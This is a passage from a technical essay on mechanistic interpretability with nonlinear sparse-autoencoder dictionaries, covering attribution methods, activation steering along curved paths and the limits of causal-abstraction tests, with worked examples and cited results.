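The graph can also misrepresent the original model, even though its sums are exact. When Ameisen and colleagues removed latents one at a time on 20 prompts, the graph's estimate of how much each latent influenced the others had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. They also perturbed activations in the original model and its replacement. One layer later, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4, and the discrepancies grew over further layers.

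All of these formulas use a fixed atom $d_s$. A latent in a general nonlinear decoder has no such atom, so its outgoing edges need another definition.

### One interaction and four attributions

Take two latents and a decoder with one interaction term:

$$\hat{x} = z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + z_1 z_2\,b .$$

Suppose $r \cdot d_1 = r \cdot d_2 = 1$, $r \cdot b = 2$, and both latents have the value 1. The readout is $1 + 1 + 2 = 4$. Four common methods divide it as follows:

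| Method | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation (removing one latent at a time) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Gradient times value | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Shapley values | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Ablation counts the interaction twice, as in the earlier two-dimensional example. The gradient with respect to $z_1$ is $1 + 2z_2 = 3$, so gradient attribution also counts it twice.

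Shapley values average a latent's contribution over every possible order of switching the latents on. Latent 1 adds 1 if switched on first and 3 if switched on second, so its Shapley value is 2. Integrated gradients raise all the latents together from a baseline to their actual values and add up the effect of each along the way. The gradient for latent 1 rises steadily from 1 to 3, averaging 2.

All of these answers are valid. Ablation correctly gives the effect of removing a single latent, but these effects don't add up to the output. Shapley values and integrated gradients do add up to the output, but the 2 they assign to each latent is not the effect of removing it from the full reconstruction. One could also report the interaction separately, giving 1 for each latent and 2 for the pair. This is the most informative account for a decoder with few interactions.

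Anyone who wants a single number per latent has to make three choices that a linear decoder makes unnecessary or much less important:

- **The baseline.** With a linear decoder, changing one latent's baseline affects only that latent's share. In the example, raising latent 1's baseline from 0 to 0.5 changes its Shapley value from 2 to 1, but it also raises latent 2's from 2 to 2.5.
- **The path.** Raising latent 1 first and latent 2 afterwards gives them 1 and 3. The reverse order gives 3 and 1, and raising them together gives 2 each.
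- **The rule for sharing credit.** Splitting an interaction equally is only one option, and Shapley values and integrated gradients can disagree about more complicated terms.

A baseline of zero also gives no credit to inactive latents, even when their inactivity matters. Ameisen and colleagues found latents for "can't answer" that other latents suppress when a question concerns a known person. To find such cases, they compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". With a Batkin prompt as the baseline, the latents suppressed in the Jordan prompt can receive credit.

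Some attribution methods assume that interactions are small. *MinShap* (2026) defines a latent's contribution by decoding with and without it while masking some of the others. It assumes that a latent that adds nothing to a small set of latents will also add almost nothing to a larger set. This is plausible if latents are nearly additive, but it fails if they contribute only through their product. If the decoder's only term were $z_1 z_2 b$, latent 1 would add nothing alone but would add $z_1 z_2 b$ when latent 2 was present.

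### Curves, polynomials and general networks

An additive curved decoder keeps most of the simplicity of the linear case. Latent $i$ contributes $r \cdot g_i(z_i)$, and with a baseline of zero, ablation, Shapley values and integrated gradients all give this amount. But gradient times value can be badly wrong. For example, a latent with $g(z) = (\cos z - 1, \sin z)$ moves the reconstruction around a circle. If $r = (0, 1)$, the latent contributes 1 at $z = \pi/2$, but gradient times value gives 0 because the curve's tangent is perpendicular to $r$ there.

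The baseline for a curved latent also needs more thought. If the latent's value encodes the day of the week, the baseline for Thursday could be Monday or no weekday at all. Both are legitimate, but Thursday's contribution can have opposite signs under the two.

With a polynomial decoder, one can still list every interaction. Koromilas and colleagues describe PolySAE's decoder as three dictionaries, for single latents, pairs and triples. The quadratic contribution of latents $i$ and $j$ together is

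$$2\lambda_2\,z_i z_j\; r \cdot C_2(u_i * u_j),$$

so one can compute it from the weights and the two latent values. The difficulty is the large number of active pairs and triples.

Integrated gradients from zero give each latent a single score, and they have an exact formula for polynomials. One computes gradient times value separately for the linear, quadratic and cubic parts, divides the quadratic result by two and the cubic result by three, and adds all three. Without these divisions, gradient times value would count quadratic terms twice and cubic terms three times.

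The choice of sharing rule first matters in the cubic part. For the term $z_1^2 z_2$ with both latents at 1, Shapley values give each latent 1/2, because the term vanishes if either is missing. Integrated gradients give latent 1 2/3 of the term and latent 2 the other 1/3, because $z_1$ appears twice in the product. It is hard to say which rule better describes what the decoder does.

A general network has no such list of terms. For a ReLU decoder, one can copy the method of attribution graphs and hold fixed which hidden units are on. The decoder is then linear, and each latent has a *local atom*, the direction in which the reconstruction moves when that latent increases slightly. But this attribution doesn't explain why the hidden units are on. For example, a unit that computes $\text{ReLU}(z_1 + z_2 - 1)$ outputs 1 when both latents are 1. With the unit frozen on, each latent contributes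 1 and a constant contributes $-1$, although the unit would be off if only one latent were 1 and the other were 0.

Exact Shapley values are infeasible to compute for such a decoder because they require its output for every subset of the active latents. With 128 active latents, as in Abraham's deep SAEs, there are more than $10^{38}$ subsets. Adding the latents in randomly sampled orders gives an estimate, but many of the resulting subsets never occur in the data. This isn't a problem for a linear decoder, because each latent contributes the same amount in every subset. But a general network wasn't trained on these subsets, so its outputs on them, and the credit computed from those outputs, may reflect accidents of training.

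### Tracing a nonlinear encoder back to earlier layers

A nonlinear encoder causes a separate problem by making it ambiguous how earlier parts of the model contributed to $z_i$. It leaves a linear decoder's contributions to a readout intact.

In the three-atom encoder, $z_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + |x_2|/\sqrt3)$. If two earlier latents $A$ and $B$ add $(1, \sqrt3)$ and $(0.5, -\sqrt3/2)$ to the activation, their contributions sum to about $(1.5, 0.87)$, which gives $z_1 = 2$. Alone, $A$ would give 2 and $B$ would give 1.

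Removing $A$ lowers $z_1$ by 1 and removing $B$ leaves it unchanged, so the two ablation effects add up to only half of the total. Shapley values assign 1.5 to $A$ and 0.5 to $B$. Integrated gradients from zero assign the whole total to $A$, because $x_2$ is positive along the entire path, which makes $B$'s two effects cancel. With a standard encoder, each latent would have a fixed share of the pre-activation, equal to the dot product of its contribution with $e_t$.

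Some strong encoders become linear once we fix which latents or units are active. After orthogonal matching pursuit has selected the active latents, each latent's value is a linear function of the activation, so we can attribute it exactly to earlier latents. Fixing which units are on also makes a ReLU multilayer encoder linear, apart from a constant term. As with frozen attention patterns, this attribution explains a latent's value but not why the encoder selected it.

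### How far local linear attribution goes

A defender of nonlinear decoders can reply that the rest of the model is nonlinear anyway. Unless the output is a linear readout of the activation, we have to replace $r$ with the gradient of the output, which changes from input to input. Attribution would then be a local approximation even with a linear decoder, and a nonlinear decoder would only add one more approximation to the many already involved.

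The reply has some force, because local approximations often work well. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, compared gradients with real interventions in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, using linear SAEs. Among single-latent ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the right sign in 91 to 97% of cases. A linear probe, which predicts the output from how it varies with the latent across prompts, was right in only 17 to 35%. When they changed a latent by as much as its maximum observed value, the gradient still had the right sign for nearly all latents. At five times that size, the gradient's prediction was off by more than half for most latents.

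In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found even closer agreement across a single MLP. They trained one SAE on an MLP's input and another on its output, with a penalty on the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the output latents with respect to the input latents. The penalty makes each output latent depend on few input latents. With top-k SAEs, only $k^2$ entries of the Jacobian can be nonzero per token, so training both SAEs takes only about twice as long as training one standard SAE. In Pythia-410M, they lowered input latents, which had a typical value of 2.5, by 1. The Jacobian almost exactly predicted the change in the output latent for 97.7% of the pairs of input and output latents.

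Some of that agreement may be easy to achieve, since the penalty pushes most derivatives towards zero and leaves little change to predict. A more important limit of such tests is that accurate predictions for one latent at a time do not show that the latents' contributions add. In the interaction example, the readout is exactly linear in $z_1$ when $z_2$ stays fixed. The gradient therefore predicts each single ablation perfectly, yet the two predictions add up to 6 when the readout is 4.

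Removing several latents together is a better test of whether their effects add. In Ma and colleagues' experiments with linear SAEs, summing the latents' individual effects ranked subsets of latents almost correctly. This suggests that later layers need not introduce large interactions of their own, at least for the prompts and latents tested. A decoder with strong interactions between latents could then be the main source of ambiguity.

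In *SCALAR*, Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) test connections between latents jointly. They decode the latents of an earlier SAE, run the model up to a later SAE, and encode the result. They rank the connections using integrated gradients through this whole computation, then keep only the top-ranked ones and measure how much the model's predictions change. The procedure doesn't require fixed atoms, so it would also work with a nonlinear decoder.

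Fillingham and colleagues also show that a sparse Jacobian does not guarantee a simple set of connections. In a four-layer toy model, Jacobian SAEs scored 8.5% better than top-k SAEs overall. They did better in the two middle layers but worse in the first and last, though the researchers suspect that poor tuning explains the first-layer result.

Agreement between attribution methods is not enough to validate them. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) trained classifiers to predict the sentiment of film reviews from SAE latents in GPT-2 Small. For a linear classifier, Shapley values, integrated gradients and gradient times value (measured from a baseline) gave identical attributions. For a small neural network, correlations between the three methods' rankings of 116 latents ranged from 0.42 to 0.80.

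The three methods' scores for the neural network correlated at only 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of each latent's measured effect on GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful", and they did not reliably predict the effect's direction. Part of the mismatch probably comes from differences between the classifier, which the scores explained, and GPT-2, which the interventions changed. The gradients that Guo and colleagues tested went through the language model itself, which may be why they did much better.

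A more flexible map can also match the original model's responses better. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues replace an MLP with a set of matrices, only a few of which are active at a time. Each active matrix transforms the whole activation, so the units have no fixed output direction and the usual attribution graph does not apply. In an 18-layer model, the Jacobian of this replacement matched the MLP's substantially better than a transcoder's did at the same $L_0$. A transcoder with $L_0$ active latents can respond to small input changes in at most $L_0$ independent directions, while each active matrix can respond to many.

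Lindsey and colleagues instead draw edges between SAE latents before and after the MLP and label each edge with the matrices that carry it. Some labels make sense, but others include matrices that select for words such as "is" and have no clear role. This work is preliminary, and it replaces a computation rather than reconstructing an activation. Still, it shows that an attribution formula can be simple because the replacement leaves out part of how the model responds.

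*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows that a transcoder with a linear decoder can have the wrong derivatives even on an input where its output is accurate. The original model takes the absolute value of each input separately, so each output depends on only one input. When one data point made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned a latent for that whole point, and its derivatives there wrongly indicated that each output depended on several inputs. Penalizing the difference between the transcoder's Jacobian and the original model's removed this latent.

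The reply therefore justifies using gradients, but the decoder's form still matters. With a linear decoder, a failed prediction of the model's output must be due to the reconstruction error or the later layers. A nonlinear decoder adds a third possible cause. That may be worth accepting if the attributions predict the effects of interventions better, but whether they do has to be measured.

### Steps for a practitioner

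1. Choose the output and the baseline before computing anything. Use zero to ask what a latent's presence contributes, and a matched prompt to ask why the model gave one answer instead of another.

2. Use the decoder's structure where it has one. For an additive curved decoder, report $r \cdot g_i(z_i)$. For a polynomial decoder, report the largest pairs separately and share their credit only if a ranking requires it.

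3. For a general decoder, remove each active latent alone, add up the effects, and compare the sum with the effect of removing all of them. In the interaction example, the sum is 6 and the joint effect is 4. A close match is reassuring, but interactions of opposite sign can cancel, so also remove some random groups.

4. If the effects don't add, measure pairs. With 64 active latents, evaluating the full set, every single removal and every pair removal takes 2,081 runs of the decoder. This is cheap for a linear readout, because the language model does not have to run again.

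5. Find out which part of the system causes the errors. First predict the effect of removing a latent with the model's gradient $r$ held fixed but the decoder evaluated exactly, as $r \cdot (g(z) - g(z'))$, where $z'$ is the code without the latent. Then rerun the model with the changed reconstruction. A gap between these two results comes from the later layers. A gap between the first result and gradient times value comes from the decoder.

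6. Keep the reconstruction error as a separate term and report its size. If the dictionary explains only part of the output, a precise division of that part can mislead.

7. Compare the predictions with those of a linear dictionary at the same L0, on the same prompts and with removals of the same size. For transcoders, the open-source tool *circuit-tracer* computes attribution graphs and runs interventions to check them, so it can supply a linear baseline for work on MLPs. If the nonlinear dictionary's attributions don't predict interventions better, the linear ones are preferable because they involve fewer choices.

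## Steering a model with a nonlinear dictionary

With a linear decoder, one usually steers by adding a multiple of a latent's atom:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, d_i .$$

A latent of a nonlinear decoder has no fixed atom, so steering takes three steps: encode the activation as $z = e(x)$, change the chosen latent to get $z'$, and decode both codes. The difference between the two reconstructions is the vector to add:

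$$x' = x + g(z') - g(z) .$$

### Keeping the reconstruction error in place

The original activation equals $g(z)$ plus a reconstruction error, so the edited activation equals $g(z')$ plus the same error, and nothing changes if $z' = z$. Some procedures, including those in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) and *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026), insert $g(z')$ itself. They replace the activation with its reconstruction even when no latent changes, so damage from the reconstruction error mixes with the effect of the edit. That damage can be large, as it was for Gao and colleagues' GPT-4 dictionary.

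The difference rule is also useful with linear decoders when the size of the edit depends on the latent's current value. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) multiplies latents by a factor $s$, which adds $(s-1)\,z_i d_i$ for each one. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, clamp a latent at a fixed value $c$, which adds $(c - z_i)\,d_i$. Clamping lowers the latent on inputs where it was above $c$ and raises it where it was below $c$. To avoid such reversals, Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, adds the same multiple of the atom everywhere.

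### Steering around a circle

In the earlier example, a latent holds an angle on the unit circle. At $(1, 0)$ the circle's tangent points straight up, so a step of length 1 along it leads to $(1, 1)$, which is well off the circle at 1.41 from the centre. Raising the latent by 1 radian instead moves the point along the circle to about $(0.54, 0.84)$.

That edit adds the vector $(-0.46, 0.84)$. Starting from $(0, 1)$, the same change of 1 radian adds $(-0.84, -0.46)$. Reusing the first vector there would lead to $(-0.46, 1.84)$, which is almost twice the circle's radius from the centre. The same change in the latent always moves the point 1 radian further around the circle, but the vector needed to do this depends on the starting point.

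If the decoder has interaction terms, the vector also depends on the other active latents. In PolySAE's polynomial decoder, raising latent $i$ by $c$ adds

$$c\,d_i + \lambda_2\, C_2\left(2c\; h * u_i + c^2\; u_i * u_i\right)$$

plus a cubic part, where $h$ and $u_i$ stand for their first 64 entries. Every active latent contributes to $h$, so the same edit can have a different direction in every context. Because of the $c^2$ term, doubling $c$ does not simply double the change.

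When a decoder maps angles to points on a unit circle, adding the reconstruction error back after an edit can change more than the angle. For example, if the encoder assigns the activation $(1.1, 0)$ an angle of 0, the decoded point is $(1, 0)$ and the error is $(0.1, 0)$. Steering by half a turn moves the decoded point to $(-1, 0)$, and adding the error gives $(-0.9, 0)$. The activation was 10% outside the circle and is now 10% inside it. If the distance from the centre encodes something, such as the model's confidence, the edit has changed that too.

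A linear dictionary can also follow the circle if the edit changes several latents together. With the four-atom dictionary from the earlier example, moving from $(1, 0)$ to $(0.54, 0.84)$ means lowering one latent from 1 to 0.54 and raising another from 0 to 0.84. A curved latent makes this simpler because one number controls the whole movement. Fel and colleagues used coordinated edits like this with a linear decoder to steer SDXL along manifolds.

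### Experiments with curved paths

Four experiments from 2026 compared steering along curved paths with steering along straight ones, but none used a sparse dictionary. Each fitted a curve or a curved space to concepts the researchers had chosen in advance. The results can therefore show that curved paths help, but not that a nonlinear dictionary would find the right ones. There are no steering results for quadratic latents.

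The method closest to a nonlinear dictionary is KANSteer, for text-to-image models. In *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026) generated images of the same scene at five ordered stages of a concept, such as straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily hair. They then trained an autoencoder with a single latent on what one block of the image model FLUX.1 added to the model's activations. The decoder computes each entry of its output with a separate learned function of the latent. To steer, they encode, shift the latent, decode, and add the resulting change in the decoder's output. If the learned curve is straight, this reduces to adding a fixed vector.

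The baseline was a straight line fitted to the same data. On the fastest version of FLUX.1, the curve scored 0.170 for whether the image changed in the direction of the text, compared with 0.108 for the line. It also lowered FID, a distance between the steered images and images prompted directly for each stage, from 47.9 to 28.6. Images steered with the curve also stayed slightly closer to the originals, so a stronger push does not explain the gain. The line tended to leave hair straight and then switch abruptly to curls, while the curve passed through wavy hair. Without refitting, the same curve lowered FID from 46.7 to 33.8 on a version of FLUX.1 that takes 50 steps per image. On the fastest version, the curve still left 47% of the variation between stages unexplained, compared with 62% for the line.

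Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the layer 28 activations for each answer, then fitted a smooth curve through these averages and a second curve through the model's average output probabilities. Distances along the two curves had correlations of 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months, and 0.999 for both letters and ages. Straight-line distances between activations correlated less well with distances along the output curve, at 0.89 for weekdays, 0.53 for months, 0.71 for letters and 0.36 for ages.

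The paper's most striking contrast, 0.99 against 0.06, comes from a different system, a small network trained to predict video frames of a car climbing out of a valley. The researchers defined "behaviour" there as a probability distribution over the car's position and computed it from distances between activations, so some of the agreement results from the method itself. The predicted frames are better evidence. Steering along the straight path made the car blur and then jump to its destination, while steering along the curve moved it smoothly up the hill.

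In the language model, Wurgaft and colleagues moved activations from one average to another along straight and curved routes, and measured how far the outputs strayed from the curve of natural outputs. On average, outputs strayed 2.8 times as far on the straight route as on the curved one, and probability often jumped between days that are not neighbours. But both routes end at the same activation, so the curved route has no advantage for someone who only wants the model to answer "Friday". Layer 28 is also close to the output, and Gupta and colleagues found that interventions there had smooth effects, while interventions at layer 2 produced steps.

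Fitting such a curve requires labelled answers in a known order. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, removed that requirement by training an autoencoder with dense latents. They trained it to make the distance between two activations' codes match the difference between the model's output probabilities for those activations. They then used the encoder's derivatives to search for the shortest path between two activations by this measure. The table shows how far outputs strayed in the two studies. Lower is better, but the scales differ, so numbers are comparable only within a study.

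| Task | Wurgaft and colleagues, straight | Labelled curve | Oozeer and colleagues, straight | Labelled curve | Learned path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 |

The learned path was more natural for weekdays and months but less natural for letters and ages. It also ended with a higher probability of the target answer on every task, by a factor of 1.2 to 5.7. This comparison is unfair to the other two methods, because they replaced only a 64-dimensional part of the activation, while the learned path replaced all 4,096 entries. When Oozeer and colleagues restricted their autoencoders to the same 64 dimensions, none of the versions they tested steered the model. The comparison also lacks a control that follows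 a straight path through all 4,096 entries. The labelled curve, Wurgaft and colleagues' method, did no better than a straight line on most tasks here. Both baselines had little effect on the model's answers in these runs. On weekdays, they made the target day the most likely answer in only 29% of cases.

*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested broader behaviours. Its method finds the main directions of variation among products of activation entries, moves along a straight line in that space, and estimates which activation corresponds to the result. It then adds back the part of the activation that the mapping missed. On multiple-choice questions, curved steering raised the probability of the target behaviour more than linear steering did in seven of eight cases. For power-seeking answers from Llama 3.2 1B, the increase was 47 points, compared with 16 for linear steering.

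On open-ended writing, linear steering did better in four of eight cases, the curved method did better in three, and one was a tie. Linear steering raised a judge's rudeness score for Llama by 86 points out of 100, compared with 26 for the curved method. The multiple-choice baseline also looks weak on Phi-3.5-mini, the second model, where linear steering shifted each of the four behaviours by less than 3 points but raised scores on the writing traits by 61 to 90. A poorly chosen steering strength could explain such a gap as easily as curvature could.

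### PolySAE's steering test

Koromilas and colleagues steered GPT-2 Small with PolySAE, a sparse dictionary. They took 27 concepts that each combine two latents, such as "Canada" and "oil" for the Keystone pipeline, and wrote 12 neutral prompts for each concept, giving 324 prompt-concept pairs. They added $\alpha(d_i + d_j)$ at layer 8 at every token and measured how highly the model ranked the target word as the next token.

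Steering raised the target's rank in 230 pairs (71%) and lowered it in three. When results were averaged by concept, PolySAE beat an ordinary SAE on 21 of the 27 concepts, by a mean of 41.5 ranks. On a prompt about a controversial cross-border pipeline, PolySAE's directions produced "Keystone XL", while the ordinary SAE's produced "Trans Mountain pipeline".

The edit adds only the two first-order directions, so it is ordinary linear steering using atoms from a dictionary with a polynomial decoder. It shows that training with products can produce useful atoms, but it does not test the products. The concepts came from PolySAE's own interaction examples, which may favour PolySAE. Koromilas and colleagues compared each summed direction with the difference between average activations with and without the concept. The mean cosine similarity was 0.37 for PolySAE and 0.31 for the SAE, with 14 of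 the 27 concepts tied.

One could test the interaction terms by comparing the full encode, edit and decode procedure with the same edit after setting $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ to zero. The steering vectors from the two edits should have the same length, since a longer vector may steer better just because it is longer. If the full edit did better on compounds left out of training, that would be evidence that the interaction terms represent something the model uses.

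### How well linear SAEs steer

Giving up fixed atoms matters less if they were never very good for steering. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, tests how well a model follows ordinary instructions while being steered towards a concept. A judge model scores each response from 0 to 2 on concept expression, instruction following and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any one makes it zero. The table shows results for Gemma 2 9B, including those that Arad and colleagues obtained by choosing latents more carefully.

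| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA (light fine-tuning) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 (supervised steering) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, as AxBench reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, no selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, best latents only | 0.546 | 0.470 |

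Arad and colleagues selected latents by raising each one on a neutral prompt and checking whether the words its atom points towards became more likely. Many latents fail this test because they detect something in the input without directly affecting what the model writes next. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* reports a similar gain, from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma 2 2B, from selecting latents by their effect on the model's confidence in its next token. However, in a later test on the same model, *From Input to Output* (2026) found that a filter based on descriptions of both what activates a latent and what it does to the output improved on no filter by 23% and on Arad and colleagues' filter by 31%. This implies that Arad and colleagues' filter did slightly worse than no filter on that model.

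Jørgensen and Hansen labelled latents by matching them to the tags on Stack Exchange posts, and chose a separate steering strength for each latent. On several of the forums, the scores came close to LoRA's but were below prompting's. Like the filtered scores, these cover only concepts for which a suitable latent was found, so they show that some SAE latents steer well but not that an SAE has a good latent for every concept.

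The effect of an edit also depends on the layer. *Editing the Goal* (2026) tested SAE edits on $\pi_{0.5}$, a model that controls robots. Replacing the latents for one goal word with those for another at layer 0 made the robot carry out the second task in 20 of 20 trials. The same kind of edit worked only partly at layer 5 and failed at layer 11. Layer 0 is only one block past the input, so editing there is close to changing the word in the instruction.

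Even a fixed direction can affect behaviour inconsistently. Duan added single atoms to activations in four language models and found that the same atom could push the output in different directions depending on context, and could disturb unrelated latents downstream. Statistics computed before steering, such as how much an atom overlaps with others, partly predicted which latents would work well for steering, but the best predictor differed between models. A nonlinear decoder therefore adds to an existing problem. It also gives up steering with fixed directions, which works well for selected latents but performs worse than prompting overall.

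### Signs that an edit has gone wrong

Steering often pushes latents far beyond their usual values. Arad and colleagues, for example, test a latent by adding ten times the largest latent value on the prompt. A linear decoder continues in the same direction at such values, but a nonlinear decoder has had no training on them. Suppose a cubic term is 5% as large as the linear term at a latent's normal value. At ten times that value, the linear term is ten times as large and the cubic term a thousand times, so the cubic term is five times as large as the linear one. Two latents at normal values can also take the decoder outside its training data if they were never active together in training.

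Butt and colleagues fitted KANSteer to the first three stages of each concept, then steered through all five. Its FID was 61.7, compared with 89.1 for a straight line fitted and tested the same way (lower is better). A straight line fitted to all five stages did better than both, with an FID of 47.9.

An edit can also give the activation an unusual length or direction. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) checks for this by comparing the activation before and after the edit. In a Qwen model, adding a vector of length 1,000 made activations 57% longer during text generation. An estimate based on the average length of the prompt's activations would have been only about 18%, because activations were shorter during generation than in the prompt. Random edits need the same check. In the robot experiments, changing random latents redirected the robot in up to 17 of 20 trials.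 This happened mostly in one type of SAE, where the random edits were typically 16 to 54 times as large as the change caused by actually changing a word.

Re-encoding an activation and decoding the result is a more informative check of whether it is still on the curve than measuring its length and direction alone. In the circle example, the encoder maps $(1, 1)$ to 45°, which decodes to $(0.71, 0.71)$ and leaves an error of length 0.41. The point reached by changing the angle has no error.

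Re-encoding also shows whether other latents moved. The new code should be close to the intended $z'$, but it may not be, because the encoder is not an exact inverse of the decoder. With a top-k encoder, strongly raising one latent can push another out of the top $k$. Some of this movement may come from a poor encoder rather than the edit, so it helps to measure the effect in later layers too. Duan counts how many latents in a later SAE change by more than 0.05 and divides by the size of the change in the model's output. Duan also measures the cosine similarity between the output change in each context and the average change. Both measures work for nonlinear edits without modification.

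A decoder can reconstruct activations well and still have poor derivatives, so small edits can point the wrong way. The seven-sided polygon from the earlier example reconstructs a circle with an error of only 0.5%, but each side has a constant direction, which differs from the circle's by up to 26° near the corners. One can test for this problem on real activations by collecting matched prompts that differ only in the feature's value and comparing the difference between their activations with $g(z') - g(z)$. In Butt and colleagues' version of this test, the average cosine similarity was 0.55 for the curve and 0.37 for the line. For hair, it was 0.88 for the curve and 0.20 for the line.

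## Testing whether the dictionary explains the model or is a second model

A multilayer encoder or decoder can do its own computation, so a latent may represent something that the dictionary computed from the activation but that the model never computes or uses. The dictionary can still have low reconstruction error, and the latent can still have a clear description. Changing the latent can even alter the model's output exactly as the description predicts.

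### A latent that the model never computes

Suppose an activation has two entries, $a$ and $b$, which are each 0 or 1. Each is 1 on half of the inputs, and the two agree on 90% of inputs. The rest of the model simply outputs $a$. A linear dictionary can give each entry its own latent, which makes L0 equal to 1. A nonlinear dictionary can instead use

$$z_1 = |a - b|, \qquad z_2 = b, \qquad \hat a = |z_2 - z_1|, \qquad \hat b = z_2 .$$

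This also reconstructs every activation exactly, and two ReLU units can compute each absolute value. Since $z_1$ is active on only 10% of inputs, L0 falls to 0.6. Sparsity therefore favours a latent for "$a$ and $b$ differ", although the model never compares them. A linear decoder could not use this latent, because no single atom fits it.

Causal abstraction is a framework for testing explanations of a network by intervening on it. A researcher proposes an algorithm with intermediate variables, and the algorithm counts as an account of the network if changing one of its variables has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. The usual test is an interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on a base input and a source input, copies the activations that supposedly hold the variable from the source run into the base run, and finishes the base run. Interchange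 intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the network's output matches the algorithm's output after the same swap.

Suppose someone proposes that the model first computes $v$, which is 1 if $a$ and $b$ differ, and then outputs 1 if exactly one of $v$ and $b$ is 1. This algorithm gives the correct output on every input. Take a base input with $a = b = 1$ and a source input with $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. The source has $v = 1$, and using that value in the base makes the algorithm output 0. Copying $z_1$ from the source into the base gives $z_1 = z_2 = 1$, which decodes to $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, so the model also outputs 0. The two agree for every other pair of inputs, so the accuracy is 100%, even though the model only copies $a$ and the dictionary does both the comparison and the recombination.

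*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) uses the same change of variables to show how it distorts interventions. Setting $a$ to 0 is a fixed edit of the activation, but in terms of the latents it copies the current value of $z_2$ into $z_1$.

### Fitting any algorithm to any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a much more general result. It concerns alignment maps, functions that translate a network's activations into the variables of a proposed algorithm and back. If an alignment map can be any invertible function of each layer, then every algorithm for a task passes the interchange test in every network that meets five conditions:

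- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
- No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer, so each activation identifies its input.
- Every layer has at least one possible activation that leads to each output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the map can identify the input from the activation, compute the algorithm's variables for that input, and store them in separate coordinates. After a swap, the inverse map can compute what the algorithm would now output and return an activation that makes the network produce it. The network only needs to have a distinct activation for each input and, for each output, some activation that produces it.

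These conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that the second holds almost surely for transformers with random initial weights, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory for models with large vocabularies, but in practice language models seem able to produce every output.

The result leads to the "non-linear representation dilemma." Linear maps may miss information that the network stores nonlinearly, while unrestricted maps succeed whatever the network does. There is no principled rule for choosing a complexity in between.

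### Untrained networks that pass the test

The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues checked whether training could find one. They used distributed alignment search, which adjusts the map by gradient descent until interventions produce the same outputs as the algorithm. The nonlinear maps were reversible neural networks of various depths and widths.

In the first task, a small network takes four vectors and outputs whether the first two and the last two are both equal pairs or both unequal pairs. Linear maps aligned the intermediate comparisons well in the early layers of a trained network but much worse in the third. Nonlinear maps were nearly perfectly accurate in every layer, so only the linear results suggest that the network had changed how it stored the comparisons by the third layer. The most complex map still exceeded 80% accuracy on this yes-or-no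 task in networks with random weights.

The second task used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. A typical prompt introduces Juana and Kristi, says that Kristi gave something away, and stops before the recipient's name. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person introduced. Nonlinear maps aligned this algorithm almost perfectly with untrained models of every size. They also aligned it, less accurately, with the fully trained 31M and 70M models, which cannot do the task. So in practice a map can succeed even when the theorem's fifth condition is not met.

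Pythia-410M began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map had nearly perfect accuracy from the start of training, while a linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's. This makes the linear result look more trustworthy, though Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify that intuition. But the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, so it may have learned part of the task itself.

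Nonlinear maps did not always succeed. On the four-vector task, an algorithm whose intermediate variable is a copy of the whole first vector stayed near 50% with every map, probably because the maps were too small. In the language task, a map trained on one set of names did poorly on a different set. That failure shows that testing with new values can expose a map that has memorized its training examples.

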